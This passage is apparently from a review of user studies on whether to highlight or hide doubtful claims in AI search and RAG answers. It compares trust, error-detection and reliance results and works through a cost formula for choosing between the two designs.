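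Everyone saw the unmarked answer first and then six marked versions in three styles. One style coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts with low scores, and the third put a number beside each part. Each style had one version that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms.

Participants in the second experiment liked colour on every phrase best of the seven designs, giving it an average rank of 2.56, against 3.56 for the runner-up and 5.14 for the unmarked answer. Colouring every phrase raised trust on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Participants also found the answer easier to check in the first experiment (4.74 against 4.29), but the difference in the second was not significant. In the second experiment, participants found answers with numbers on single terms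 harder to check than plain text (3.57 against 4.81).

Neither experiment included a version with text hidden or tested whether people could tell right claims from wrong ones. The fixed order is another weakness, because participants rated the colours after reading the answer and learning that the system compared it with the source.

That order may explain why marking raised trust here but not in Do and Geyer's experiment. In the first experiment, 87 of the 104 participants had already rated the unmarked answer's accuracy as low or middling. Their trust rose when the colours confirmed their doubts, while trust fell among the 17 who had thought it accurate. Do and Geyer's participants saw only one form and had to open the source themselves, so they had less chance to notice that the marks were right.

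### Orange and green marks in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested highlighting on a much larger scale, in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. One group of 817 saw the answers with highlighting, and a comparison group of 814 saw the same answers without it.

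Green highlighting meant that a Google search had found content similar to the statement. Orange meant that the search had found content that probably differed from it, or nothing relevant. Li and Aral added the highlighting by hand, and each answer had either both colours or only orange.

Highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share them by 0.18. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with orange and green together. If about half the answers had each version, these averages imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together hardly changed it, although Li and Aral describe highlighting as reducing trust in both versions. Green marks may therefore offset the warning from orange marks, which is a risk of colouring every phrase.

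Participants also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer and clicked less on the page. The highlighted answers had no source links, so fewer clicks do not mean that people checked fewer sources. Participants also didn't have to find an error or act on an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower trust was useful.

Li and Aral asked whether the answer was accurate, believable and trustworthy, whereas Do and colleagues asked about trust in the AI system. People can reasonably trust a system more when it points out its own errors, even as they trust its answer less. This would explain much of the apparent conflict between the two results.

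### When marks help people find errors

Two other experiments found that highlighting improved performance. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people used an AI search tool to choose between cars by size and cargo space. The tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one model, and people relied on it. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and choose more accurately.

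Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested ways of marking doubtful sentences in a RAG system's answers. Twelve people answered 2,880 quiz questions about fictional company documents. They worked from system answers with planted errors and could open the documents. They answered 78.1% of the questions correctly without marks, 84.4% when doubtful sentences were marked in one colour, and 87.5% when separate colours distinguished contradictions from claims missing from the documents. Adding explanations brought no further gain (86.9%), although participants tended to rank this version most useful.

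The detector in that experiment was unusually good. It flagged all 104 unsupported sentences and only 19 of the 501 supported ones. Accuracy was lower in a small follow-up in which the researchers deliberately reversed labels.

Less reliable marks can increase agreement with the AI instead of helping people catch its errors. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded individual words according to how low a probability the generator had assigned them, the same kind of signal that Bo and colleagues used for highlighting. People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time with the shading and 67.4% without it, but were no more accurate.

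The reliability of the labels alone cannot explain the poor result for orange highlighting in Do and Geyer's experiment, because people produced those labels. The number of marks might explain it. Kamei and colleagues planted at most two errors in each answer, while the biographies had about 15. A few marks help readers see where to look, but when nearly half the text is marked, they have almost as much to check as before.

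### The arguments for hiding and for marking

Hiding doubtful text keeps any false claims in it from misleading users. It also requires no effort from users, many of whom will not check a marked claim. In Do and Geyer's study, highlighting did not lead participants to open the source more often.

However, when the detector wrongly flags supported text, hiding it deprives users of that text, often without their knowing what they have lost. Do and Geyer warn against applying their findings to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. As a compromise, they suggest letting users reveal hidden text by hovering over it. This addresses much of the problem, as long as users can see where text has been hidden.

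When a detector wrongly flags a sound claim, highlighting takes a moment of the user's attention, whereas hiding removes the claim. With highlighting, users who have the source at hand can overrule the detector, and they can still read claims that are true but unsupported. Truthful information about sources can help people choose between answers. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of RAG answers, one better than the other. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 when explanations disclosed its sources or the other answer's shortcomings.

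The best reply is that users who can check a claim may not do so. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence for each claim lowered 26 participants' trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing uncertainty scores on each step of an argument led participants to open fewer links and search the web less. Putting the relevant passage beside the marked claim would make checking quicker, but some users would still not check.

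The earlier cost rule can help an operator choose, if applied to single claims. Suppose that losing a sound claim costs 1, an unnecessary mark costs 0.1, and reading an unmarked unsupported claim costs 2. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, single-colour marks reduced wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 15.6%, so about 70% of the errors remained. If 70% of the harm also remains, hiding is cheaper than marking when the chance that a flagged claim is unsupported exceeds

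(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 + 0.7 × 2) = 0.39.

When 5% of claims are unsupported, only 30% of the flags in the example are right, so highlighting is better. In the biographies, 86% would be right, so hiding is better. If the harm from an unsupported claim is set at 5 instead of 2, the share of correct flags above which hiding is better falls to 20%, and hiding is better in both cases.

This calculation leaves out the unsupported claims that the detector misses. If users trust those claims more when the detected ones are hidden, hiding is worth less than the formula implies. Do and Geyer's experiment could not measure that effect, because no false claims remained after removal.
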